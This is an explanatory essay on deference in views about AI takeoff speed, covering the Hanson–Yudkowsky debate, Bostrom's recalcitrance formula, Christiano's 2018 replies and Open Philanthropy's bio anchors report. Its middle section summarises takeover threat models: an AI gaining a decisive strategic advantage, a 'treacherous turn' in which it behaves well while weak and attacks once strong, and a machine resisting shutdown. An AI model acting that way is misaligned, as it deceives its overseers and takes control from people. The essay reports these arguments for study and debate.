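# Deference to prominent thinkers in views on AI takeoff speed

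## What do AI takeoff and deference mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Nobody has observed a takeoff, but a small group of writers has argued since the 2000s about how long one would last. Most of the debate is about whether it would be fast or slow. A fast takeoff would take days to months, usually with little visible economic effect beforehand. In a slow takeoff, AI would progress continuously over years and have large effects on the economy before any system was superhuman. A slow takeoff may still be rapid by historical standards.

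Many more people hold a view on AI takeoff speed than have worked through the arguments for it. Some of them have deferred, meaning that they hold the view because someone they trust holds it. It is an open question how much of the opinion on takeoff speed formed this way, and whether the people being deferred to had earned that trust. Answering this requires careful use of terms that writers on the subject often use loosely.

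### Takeoff, timelines and the chance of catastrophe

Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with timelines, which are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. Nick Bostrom strictly separated the two in *Superintelligence* (2014). A person may think human-level AI is very distant, or have no idea when it will arrive, and still be sure that progress beyond it will be fast. Both are also separate from the probability of catastrophe, which is the chance that AI kills most people or permanently takes control away from them.

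A person can combine any views on when human-level AI will arrive, how quickly it will then pass far beyond human ability, and how likely catastrophe is without contradiction. Ana, a hydrologist who reads about AI in her spare time, might expect human-level AI only in 2070 and expect it to pass far beyond human ability within a week. She might still put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, because she thinks four decades are enough to work out how to control such a system. She could then read something that moved her date to 2030 but still expect the later change to take a week. Or she could come to expect that change to take ten years and raise the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent, having decided that governments and companies would hand over control step by step and never get it back.

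The timing, speed and danger of AI takeoff are separate questions, but the answers can bear on one another. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) comes soon than if it comes late. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though not clearly so, because AI would already have upended the economy and much of society before it became superhuman. A reader can reject either claim, so a poll on when human-level AI will arrive does not show what respondents think about takeoff speed. Much of the evidence about deference in this field concerns dates or danger rather than takeoff speed.

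### How fast is fast?

Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, classified takeoffs by how long they last. A takeoff begins when a machine matches the "human baseline", the intellectual capability of a representative adult with access to the information sources and technology of 2014. It ends at what he called strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

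Bostrom described what people could do during a takeoff of each length. Over decades, they could train experts, negotiate treaties, and try a different safeguard when one failed. Over months or years, they could apply existing institutions and security systems to the problem but would have no time to build new ones. Over hours, everything would depend on preparations already in place: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable. His time ranges also don't cover every case, such as a takeoff lasting three weeks.

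Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, instead defined a fast takeoff as one lasting days, weeks or months and a slow takeoff as one lasting years or decades. Their division is closer to how people have mostly argued about takeoff since.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. At the familiar growth rate of 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, around six times that rate, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent, more than thirty times that rate.

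The four-year interval has to be complete before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which output at least doubled, unless the economy had been shrinking.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, lists Bostrom's bands alongside Christiano's test and says that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. The two definitions can label the same takeoff differently. Suppose a machine reaches human level in 2035, the world economy doubles between the start of 2035 and the end of 2038, it doubles again during 2039, and strong superintelligence arrives in 2041. This takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow by Christiano's test. A reported belief in "slow takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing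 which definition the person had in mind.

Christiano chose an economic test because he thought the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, and he took his opponents to believe that weaker systems would be far less useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of fast takeoff, gave the opposite answer to the test in a long online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until everybody died within seconds.

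If regulation and habit keep useful AI out of the economy, output may hardly change while the systems improve, which is a weakness of Christiano's test. Yudkowsky's reply gives an example. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. Tom Davidson, who wrote a long report on takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addresses this problem in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* by separating capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI's abilities improve around the arrival of AGI) from impact takeoff (how quickly AI's effects on some part of the world grow). Christiano's test measures impact, while Bostrom's bands measure capability. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them, whether or not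 anyone uses it.

The word "slow" is itself disputed. Christiano argued that slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would have larger effects sooner, before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because, he said, people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the large effects to come later, counting from 2021. Christiano was measuring from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky from the present day. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a later essay, also objects to the name.

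### One forecaster, two numbers

Deference is adopting a view because another person holds it, rather than because one has checked the reasons for it. In the discussion under his post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) drew a distinction that also applies to takeoff speed. Someone defers if they change their mind on learning what a trusted person believes, without engaging with that person's argument, but not if they hear an argument and are persuaded by it.

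An independent impression, also called an inside view, is what a person would believe from their own reading of the arguments, leaving aside what others believe. It can include other people's arguments, to the extent that the person finds them convincing. An all-things-considered view is what the person believes after also taking account of what others believe.

Suppose Ana has read Bostrom and Christiano carefully, and on the arguments alone she gives fast takeoff a credence (a degree of belief, stated as a probability) of 10 per cent. Four researchers, all better informed than she is, put it near 60 per cent. She gives their opinion a weight of 40 per cent, which is called her deference weight, and her own reading the remaining 60 per cent. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 per cent.

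If Ana had to place a bet, she should use 30. For a friend collecting opinions, 10 would be more useful, because the 30 already reflects the views of the four researchers. If the friend had also spoken to the researchers and recorded Ana's 30 as a separate opinion, their views would be counted twice. Clarke suspected that this was happening with timelines on a large scale, and that people were treating each other's dates as independent when most of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". His figure of ten was a guess.

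People use the word "deference" in different senses. One commenter on Clarke's post, who knew it from formal epistemology, took it to mean adopting another person's probability outright, whereas people in the discussion seemed to use it for any shift towards that person's view, or for treating the view as evidence. These senses can have opposite effects. Suppose a man is 90 per cent sure of a fast takeoff and learns that a respected friend is 70 per cent sure. He becomes less confident if he adopts the friend's number, but more confident if he treats the friend's leaning as further evidence for a fast takeoff.

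Clarke's distinction between argument and trust is also harder to draw in practice than in theory. Another commenter argued that when an expert gives a date and some technical reasons for it, listeners may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the expert. Someone else in the thread recalled reading Yudkowsky's collected essays in 2014 and 2015 and thinking the case that AI is dangerous made sense, but still "mostly deferring to Eliezer" after noticing how much smarter he was. This is one person's memory, and it concerns AI risk rather than takeoff speed, but it gives a reason to doubt even sincere claims of having been convinced by the arguments.

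### Why people defer, and why it is hard to check

People form most of their beliefs by deferring to others. A patient accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis, and the cardiologist trusts engineers about the physics of the scanner. Deferring is sensible when it is easier to find out who knows better than to learn the subject, and it often produces more accurate beliefs than working alone. A newcomer to AI who gave no weight to people who have thought about takeoff for fifteen years would be relying heavily on a few weekends of reading.

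Deference has drawbacks. A conclusion is easier to pass on than the reasons for it, so a person at the end of a long chain may not know what would count against the view. If the person at the start of the chain changes their mind, the followers may find out late or never.

People can check whether doctors and weather forecasters deserve their trust. For example, anyone can collect the days on which a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain and count how many were wet. This tests the forecaster's calibration, the match between stated credences and how often the predicted things happen. Predictions about takeoff can't be tested this way, because takeoff has not happened, may happen only once and, on Yudkowsky's account, would leave no one alive to check them. Warning signs are also lopsided as evidence. A four-year doubling of the world economy would count heavily for Christiano, but its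 absence so far does little to separate him from Yudkowsky, since Christiano expects it only once AI is much more capable and Yudkowsky does not expect it at all.

People therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as a thinker's track record of predictions on other subjects, the apparent quality of their arguments, or their professional standing. None of these tests the claim itself, and detailed knowledge of present-day AI does not show how systems that nobody has built yet will behave.

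The field is also small. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* thanks 27 people for feedback, including Yudkowsky, Christiano, Cotton-Barratt and several of Davidson's colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Showing a draft to people who disagree is good practice and no sign of deference, but a reader who seeks a second opinion on takeoff may well find someone who helped shape the first. An information cascade is possible in such a group, where people follow earlier opinions and ignore their own evidence, so that later agreement adds no information.

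### The people and the institutions

Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who in 2000 co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main early opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who expected AI to speed up economic growth enormously but doubted that a single project would outrun the rest of the world. Christiano worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who worked at Bostrom's institute, came to criticise both the early arguments about AI risk and people's trust in Yudkowsky. Ajeya Cotra wrote the 2020 report known as bio anchors, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI.

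Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy. The funder began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The AI reports that made it influential in this debate came out under the old name.

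Much of the debate took place on two websites. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, is a forum about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Authors often post the same essay on both, and other people named in these paragraphs frequently reply.

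## How did fast takeoff become the standard assumption, and why did many people leave it?

For about a decade, the best-known arguments that AI could wipe out humanity assumed a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued for this assumption at some length, but many people encountered it as one step in a longer argument about why AI is dangerous. In 2018 other researchers began to publish detailed objections, and opinion started to shift away from fast takeoff.

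### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

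Good's reasoning doesn't establish how long the explosion would take. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design a successor twice as good. If the easy improvements then run out, and each further doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the first five doublings take 31 years in total. The machines would keep improving, but too slowly for the process to count as an explosion.

Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be fast. Human engineers have built better and better computers using brains that stayed the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code also becomes better at rewriting code. He expected this feedback loop to either stall or accelerate rapidly. He thought steady growth over many years was unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

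The world economy doesn't fit this argument well. People reinvest its output to produce more, yet for two centuries it has neither fizzled out nor exploded. An AI improving itself might also have to wait for things its intelligence can't speed up much, such as new chips or the results of long experiments. Yudkowsky replied that no earlier process had improved the intelligence doing the work, so past growth is a poor guide.

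### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about takeoff speed in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, together with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, rapid increase in an AI's abilities.

Garfinkel quotes several of the book's main passages in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an essay mainly about Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster. In one of them, Yudkowsky describes the future he tended to picture as "a brain in a box in a basement", a borrowed phrase that he loved. In this scenario, a programming team much like the hopeful AI teams of the time has some deep new insights, combines them with published research, and works in a basement for a while. The team builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself,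 and an intelligence explosion follows.

When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had developed the necessary nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude (about 66 doublings) in not much more than a week.

Several of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking a small team could do this came from biology. A human genome has about three billion letters, each of which takes two bits to store, so it fits in roughly 750 megabytes. That includes the instructions for the whole body, as well as whatever makes a newborn's brain able to learn physics, so he inferred that general intelligence doesn't need an enormous program. He also thought the brain didn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system, and he noted that natural selection, which amounts to a simple algorithm, had produced the human mind.

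A short program may still be very hard to find, and running it may take a lot of computation. The rules of chess fit on a page, but their length doesn't indicate how long it takes to learn to play well. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and a newborn needs two decades of experience before it can do physics.

Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees had more influence. The two species separated only a few million years ago and their brains have much the same architecture, yet chimpanzees do no science at all. Yudkowsky attributed this gap to a small improvement in architecture, and concluded that a similar improvement could take an AI from nearly useless to far more capable than any human.

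Hanson thought Yudkowsky gave too much weight to architecture and too little to computing power and "content", meaning the particular knowledge that a mind or program can draw on. Hanson saw a mind as useful mainly because it knows a vast number of separate things, which many contributors have to gather piece by piece because no single insight can supply them. Yudkowsky replied by citing chimpanzees again, saying that there is no branch of science in which having more relevant content lets them do better than people.

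As an economist, Hanson also doubted that one team could get so far ahead. Companies copy one another, hire one another's staff and buy components they cannot make themselves. A project in a basement would have to outperform all of them together, without trading with them. Farming and industry each sped up economic growth enormously, and both times the gains spread far beyond the first people to use the new methods.

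Hanson also thought progress could be fast. In another 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*, he estimated that if the next transition resembled the last two, the world economy would soon double between once a week and once a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system would capture the gains. If the growth is spread across thousands of competing companies and machines, no single AI gets far enough ahead to take over.

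Hanson may have lost support because he expected the first human-level AIs to be uploads, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes Hanson's ideas as a bit weird in 2008 and weirder since, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. Hanson's points about content and competition don't depend on uploads, but a reader who found uploads far-fetched could easily have dismissed them too.

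### Bostrom's ratio

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for MIRI. He defined the central issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He again drew part of his evidence from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging our ancestors' brains if each enlargement had brought much less benefit than the last. He presented the report as a set of open questions, and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a mathematical curve and check the curve against history.

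A year later, Bostrom gave a simple formula for the question in *Superintelligence*, in which a system's intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves.

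The formula doesn't imply a fast takeoff. Suppose that after the crossover the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, and that intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1, with time measured in years. The speed of takeoff then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
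|---|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| halves | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| doubles | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

If recalcitrance keeps halving, intelligence doubles faster and faster and would become infinite after exactly one year, so the formula must break down before then, though perhaps not before the system is far beyond any human. If recalcitrance keeps doubling, takeoff lasts for decades even though the system does all the research on itself. Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't show whether Yudkowsky or his critics are right.

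Bostrom had to argue that recalcitrance would be low around the human level, and he gave several reasons. A single missing insight might separate a weak system from a strong one. When someone found it, there might already be enough computing power to run the new system on thousands of machines at once. A system that had just learned to read properly could absorb the contents of the internet. He also followed Yudkowsky in arguing that the difference between a dull person and a brilliant one looks large only to other people. It is small on a scale that includes mice and superintelligences, so an AI might pass through the whole human range quickly.

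These mostly describe how a jump could happen. In one of his examples, an AI has two parts and can do little until the slower part reaches a threshold, and then its overall performance climbs steeply. The jump is only as sudden as the improvement in the slower part, and the example gives no reason to expect that improvement to be sudden.

### A premise that came with the argument

Most readers of *Superintelligence* cared more about whether AI might kill them than about growth formulas, and the answer depended on takeoff speed. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski worked out which parts of Bostrom's case require AI to jump ahead abruptly. He did not measure how many people believed the arguments for AI risk.

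Bostrom's claim that one AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world, requires a sudden jump in AI ability, because otherwise that AI would face rivals of nearly equal ability. His claim that people could not learn to control AI by trial and error also requires a jump, because gradual progress would give them weaker systems to practise on. The "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win, requires a jump as well. If AI improved gradually, some systems would probably attempt deception before they were good at it, and get caught.

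Readers convinced by Bostrom's argument for catastrophe had therefore accepted an abrupt jump, perhaps without thinking about it. They could also easily have passed that premise on without stating it, for example by explaining to a friend why a superintelligent machine might resist being switched off without mentioning that the danger depended on how suddenly the machine appeared.

Garfinkel described another gap in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He separated two jumps that people often merged. In the first, the world goes from narrow AI systems with little economic effect to a single system about as capable as a person, within perhaps a day or a month. In the second, that system goes from human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had discussed the second jump extensively. Garfinkel could not remember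 anything in *Superintelligence* that directly argued for the first, although the risk arguments often assumed it.

Whether the earlier jump happens makes a large difference. If AI systems have already automated most of science, commerce and government by the time one of them can do everything a person can, that system arrives in a world full of other capable machines, so it is much less able to surprise or overpower people.

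Garfinkel had picked up the arguments for the earlier jump mostly from conversations and scattered paragraphs. Some people relied on the chimpanzee comparison, and others on the hope of one great insight. A third group thought that progress depended mainly on computing power and that machines would soon have about as much of it as the brain. Because AI in 2020 was still so limited, they inferred from this belief about timelines that a jump must be coming.

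However, not everyone who accepted the case for AI risk believed in fast takeoff. In the discussion under a repost of Adamczewski's essay, one commenter had the impression that many people who worried about a sudden jump thought it less than 50 per cent likely, and perhaps very unlikely, but worth preparing for because it would be so dangerous. To an outsider, someone who works on fast takeoff full-time but gives it a 15 per cent chance looks much like someone who expects it.

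### The replies of 2018

The detailed replies to the argument for fast takeoff that people now cite most came late. AI Impacts published its review of the arguments for a sudden jump on 23 February 2018, and Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* the next day, nearly ten years after the 2008 debate and almost four years after *Superintelligence*. There had been earlier objections, including Hanson's response to Bostrom, *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), but someone who became interested in AI risk in 2015 could read a book in favour of the argument and would have struggled to find a critique of comparable length. Even in 2020, Garfinkel's interviewers summarised him as finding that very few sceptical experts had gone through the classic risk arguments point by point.

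Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before the good version. Somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at research before anybody builds a brilliant one. The mediocre system will be worth a lot of money, so companies will use it widely, and it will already have changed the world by the time the brilliant one arrives.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that makes AI research 10 per cent faster should come before one that makes it twice as fast, and that one should come before one that makes it a hundred times faster. He accepted that AI would speed up its own development and that growth would become extraordinarily quick, but he denied that this was a reason to expect a jump.

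He also had a new answer to the chimpanzee comparison. Chimpanzees are bad at science and technology because these abilities have little to do with a chimpanzee's survival and reproduction, so evolution hardly selected for them. When the pressures on our ancestors changed and such abilities became useful, evolution improved them quickly. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so an AI at the "chimpanzee" stage of development should be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

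This reply is strong only if developers are optimising for the right abilities. If they spend ten years training systems to do well on tests that miss something needed to run a research programme, the ability to run one could improve suddenly once they aim at it, repeating evolution's pattern. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later essay that examines the reply in detail, moved its author slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The essay also notes that any takeoff Christiano had in mind would still be much faster than mainstream opinion expected.

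Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, went further and rejected the comparison between evolution and AI training. Animals take billions of learning steps during their lifetimes, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and their genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Humans advanced abruptly once language and culture let them pass on much of what they had learned. AI developers don't discard everything a system has learned after each small change to its design, so on Pope's account they have no comparable loss to stop.

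AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) approaches the question through the history of technology. It measures the size of a jump in years of ordinary progress. If the best score on a translation test has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system adds 20 points at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Large discontinuities are extremely rare across all technologies. AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, looked for arguments that AI would be an exception and found none that it considered convincing, though it noted that many thinkers disagreed and regarded the question as open.

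A low rate of past jumps doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because progress can be continuous and still very steep. If abilities near the human level rise fast enough, a developer with a two-month lead could gain a decisive advantage without any jump. AI Impacts was also measuring jumps around the arrival of AGI, which is close to Garfinkel's earlier jump but differs from the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it.

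### MIRI's answer

MIRI responded almost immediately, but briefly. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, posted on LessWrong on 1 March 2018, collected remarks by Yudkowsky and by Nate Soares, then MIRI's director. Yudkowsky was grateful for the review. He accepted that evolution had not selected for skill in science and engineering, but did not see why that answered the point that our ancestors had become good at them so quickly.

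Soares thought that "discontinuity" was usually a misreading of his position. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the designs to improve very steeply once they started working. He compared this with the early days of Google's search engine, when it went from not working to working at least a little. He expected that occasionally a new system would "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". Grace replied that she had used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the system before it, not a sudden leap during a single system's training.

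A longer answer took more than three years to appear. In April 2019 a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals were. A MIRI staff member replied that his colleagues had not changed their minds, but that a proper reply had many parts and their time was limited. He evidently thought some people might stop working out their own views on takeoff until Yudkowsky had written a post, and he said this would be bad.

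Yudkowsky finally went through Christiano's essay in September 2021, commenting on it line by line, and the two men then argued at length in a chat that MIRI published that autumn. Much of their argument was about whether important ideas can stay hidden. Christiano said small ideas rarely have large effects without much more work. He argued that in a big industry such as semiconductors or machine learning, so many people have already searched for improvements that anyone hoping to do much better should expect to need many new ones. He thought a powerful secret that took little work to find was plausible mainly in a tiny field that nobody had thought worth searching.

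Yudkowsky did not accept that gradual effects had to come first. He compared asking what earlier AI systems would do to the economy with asking how much *Homo erectus* had contributed to global warming. Our ancestors had no noticeable effect on the climate for most of their history, and an observer could not have predicted their later effect from the steady growth of their brains. Christiano replied that AI systems improve gradually on measures such as how long they take to finish a task, and asked why a group of AIs working on its own would make almost no progress and then suddenly make a great deal.

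They still disagreed after the exchange. Both were reasoning from cases that resemble AI in some respects, but they disagreed about which resemblances matter, and no fact available in 2021 could have settled that.

### How far opinion moved

In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel gave some figures that he described as somewhat made up. He put the chance of a really large jump of the kind in the classic arguments below 10 per cent. He gave at least a one in three chance that the world would at some point start changing radically faster than it does now. If it did, he thought the shift to the faster pace had less than a 5 per cent chance of taking two years or less.

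In 2022 he wrote that many people in the field no longer found the arguments for sudden takeoff compelling. He did not claim that the field had reached a consensus against it, and he had been just as careful in 2020, when he told Lempel that plenty of people disagreed with him, especially at MIRI. Even Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, had not ruled out a fast one. After talking to him, Alexander reported that Christiano still gave it about a one in three chance.

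Fast takeoff had also become easier to give up, because people who had built careers on the danger of AI could now drop the idea without leaving those careers. As Adamczewski described, Christiano and Grace argued that AI could be disastrous even if it progressed gradually, because systems with the wrong goals might spread through the economy until human values no longer had much influence. Other writers worried about misuse of AI, or about AI making war between great powers more likely. After attending a conference on AI in early 2019, Richard Ngo listed at least six distinct serious arguments for working on AI safety in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019).

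The newer arguments were not necessarily better supported. Garfinkel complained that many of them amounted to a couple of recent blog posts, and said he would be uncomfortable recommending spending millions of dollars on that basis.

### New arguments or new authorities?

People may have moved away from fast takeoff because they read Christiano and Grace and found their reasons better than Yudkowsky's. Or they may have noticed that Christiano, a respected alignment researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with Yudkowsky, and begun deferring to Christiano instead.

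Part of the case for slow takeoff did not change between 2008 and 2018, so comparing the two years gives a rough test of deference. Alexander describes Christiano's essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. If the old arguments persuaded few people when Hanson, an economist who expected brain uploads, made them, but many when Christiano, an alignment researcher, did, it probably mattered who was making them.

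But other things changed in those ten years as well. The reply about chimpanzees may have been what persuaded people. By 2018, researchers had also made rapid progress by training neural networks on more data with more computing power. This fits better with Hanson's emphasis on content and hardware than with the idea of a clever program written in a basement. In October 2017, though, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because it had surpassed all human knowledge of Go after a few days of playing against itself.

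The lack of discussion is a little suspicious. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes Christiano's argument about evolution as influential and expresses disappointment at how little people had engaged with it. People who change their minds because of an argument often test it, extend it or dispute parts of it, but little of this had appeared in print. But people who simply agree with an argument seldom publish their agreement.

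A 2019 discussion on LessWrong contains some of the few first-hand accounts. The user who asked for rebuttals wrote that the longer MIRI took to reply, the less weight he gave to the possibility that its researchers were right. His trust in them fell, but new arguments prompted the change, because he had seen a challenge and was drawing conclusions from the lack of an answer. Another participant worked mostly on the assumption of continuous takeoff because he had no model of his own that predicted a fast one, which sounds more like an independent judgement. Similarly, Garfinkel found the classic arguments quite convincing at first and came to doubt them after examining them closely. All three cared enough about the subject to discuss it in public, so they are a poor guide to people who had only picked up the prevailing view.

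Nobody seems to have collected better evidence, though there are several ways to do it. A researcher could show readers the same case for slow takeoff under Christiano's name, under Hanson's and under no name, and compare how much their opinions moved. The researcher could also ask people who had changed their minds to explain the reply about chimpanzees, since someone persuaded by it should be able to reconstruct it. Their credences could be informative too. Someone who fully adopted Christiano's opinion should give fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so a person who gives it 3 per cent has either found further reasons or heard only that Christiano believes in slow takeoff.

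People may also have changed their minds less than it appears. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo suggested several possible explanations, including that readers had misinterpreted the early writers or that those writers had overemphasised some of their beliefs, which would make the shift partly one of emphasis. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay thought that people who worried mainly about the misuse of AI surely existed in 2010, but that more of them counted as part of the AI risk community by 2019. If a hundred people who give fast takeoff a 60 per cent chance are joined by a hundred who give it 20 per cent, the average falls to 40 per cent although nobody has changed their mind.

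New arrivals probably don't account for the whole shift away from fast takeoff. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, most researchers now give less weight to the catastrophe scenario in Yudkowsky's early arguments than they did when they entered the field, which suggests that individual researchers also changed their views. But fast takeoff was only one part of that scenario, and the finding doesn't show whether an argument or a person changed their minds.

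## How did Open Philanthropy's reports become reference points?

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in blog posts and chats. From 2020, Open Philanthropy published long reports that gave a probability for each year and included models readers could rerun with their own numbers. Most of these reports are about timelines or the danger from AI. Only Davidson's is mainly about takeoff speed, and he took one of its most important inputs from Cotra's earlier report on timelines.

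### Why a funder wanted reports on AI

Which grants are worth making depends on how soon AI will arrive. Funding doctoral students makes sense if human-level AI is forty years away, but if it is six years away, most will finish too late to help. Open Philanthropy also had an unusual amount of money at stake. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander put its resources at $20 billion and thought it probably held most of the money in AI safety.

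Open Philanthropy began building a "worldview investigations" team around the start of 2019, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined its staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalled that an early summary of the hypotheses the team was examining was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Staff members wrote the main reports on all four. Cotra's bio anchors and Carlsmith's study of how much computation the brain performs dealt with "soon", and Davidson's takeoff report with "fast". Davidson and David Roodman covered "big" in their work on economic growth, and Carlsmith covered "bad" in his work on the risk that AI systems would seek power.

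Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks trends in AI, helped by coding Davidson's model and running the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Open Philanthropy was one of Epoch's funders. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558 for work of this kind, alongside much larger grants for general support. Epoch's involvement was therefore not an independent check on the funder's views, though Epoch may have been free to disagree.

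In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), one commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy's investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review of the drafts. The commenter thought that the reviewers of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI included Soares, of MIRI, who strongly disagreed with its conclusions.

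The team was trying to make deference unnecessary. According to Carlsmith, it wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point out the mistake, even if they didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers. Its model was GiveWell's public calculations about malaria nets. The team also knew that most of its audience would never read the reports that closely, but hoped that some would spot-check a few pages. Someone who checks three pages, finds them careful and accepts the other two hundred is still deferring, though with better grounds than someone who has only heard the author's name.

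### From brains to a date

Cotra (2020) released the bio anchors report on LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines* and asked for comments. The report estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive. Cotra defined this as software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She quantified this as raising world economic growth about tenfold, to 20 or 30 per cent a year, if people used the software wherever it was profitable. She did not estimate takeoff speed.

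Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and then when someone could afford that much. She measured computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 FLOPs.

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative AI would need, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, the "anchors" in the report's name.

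| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while a child grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a network of about the brain's power on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, on tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, on tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
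| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since they first appeared | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor implies | 10% |

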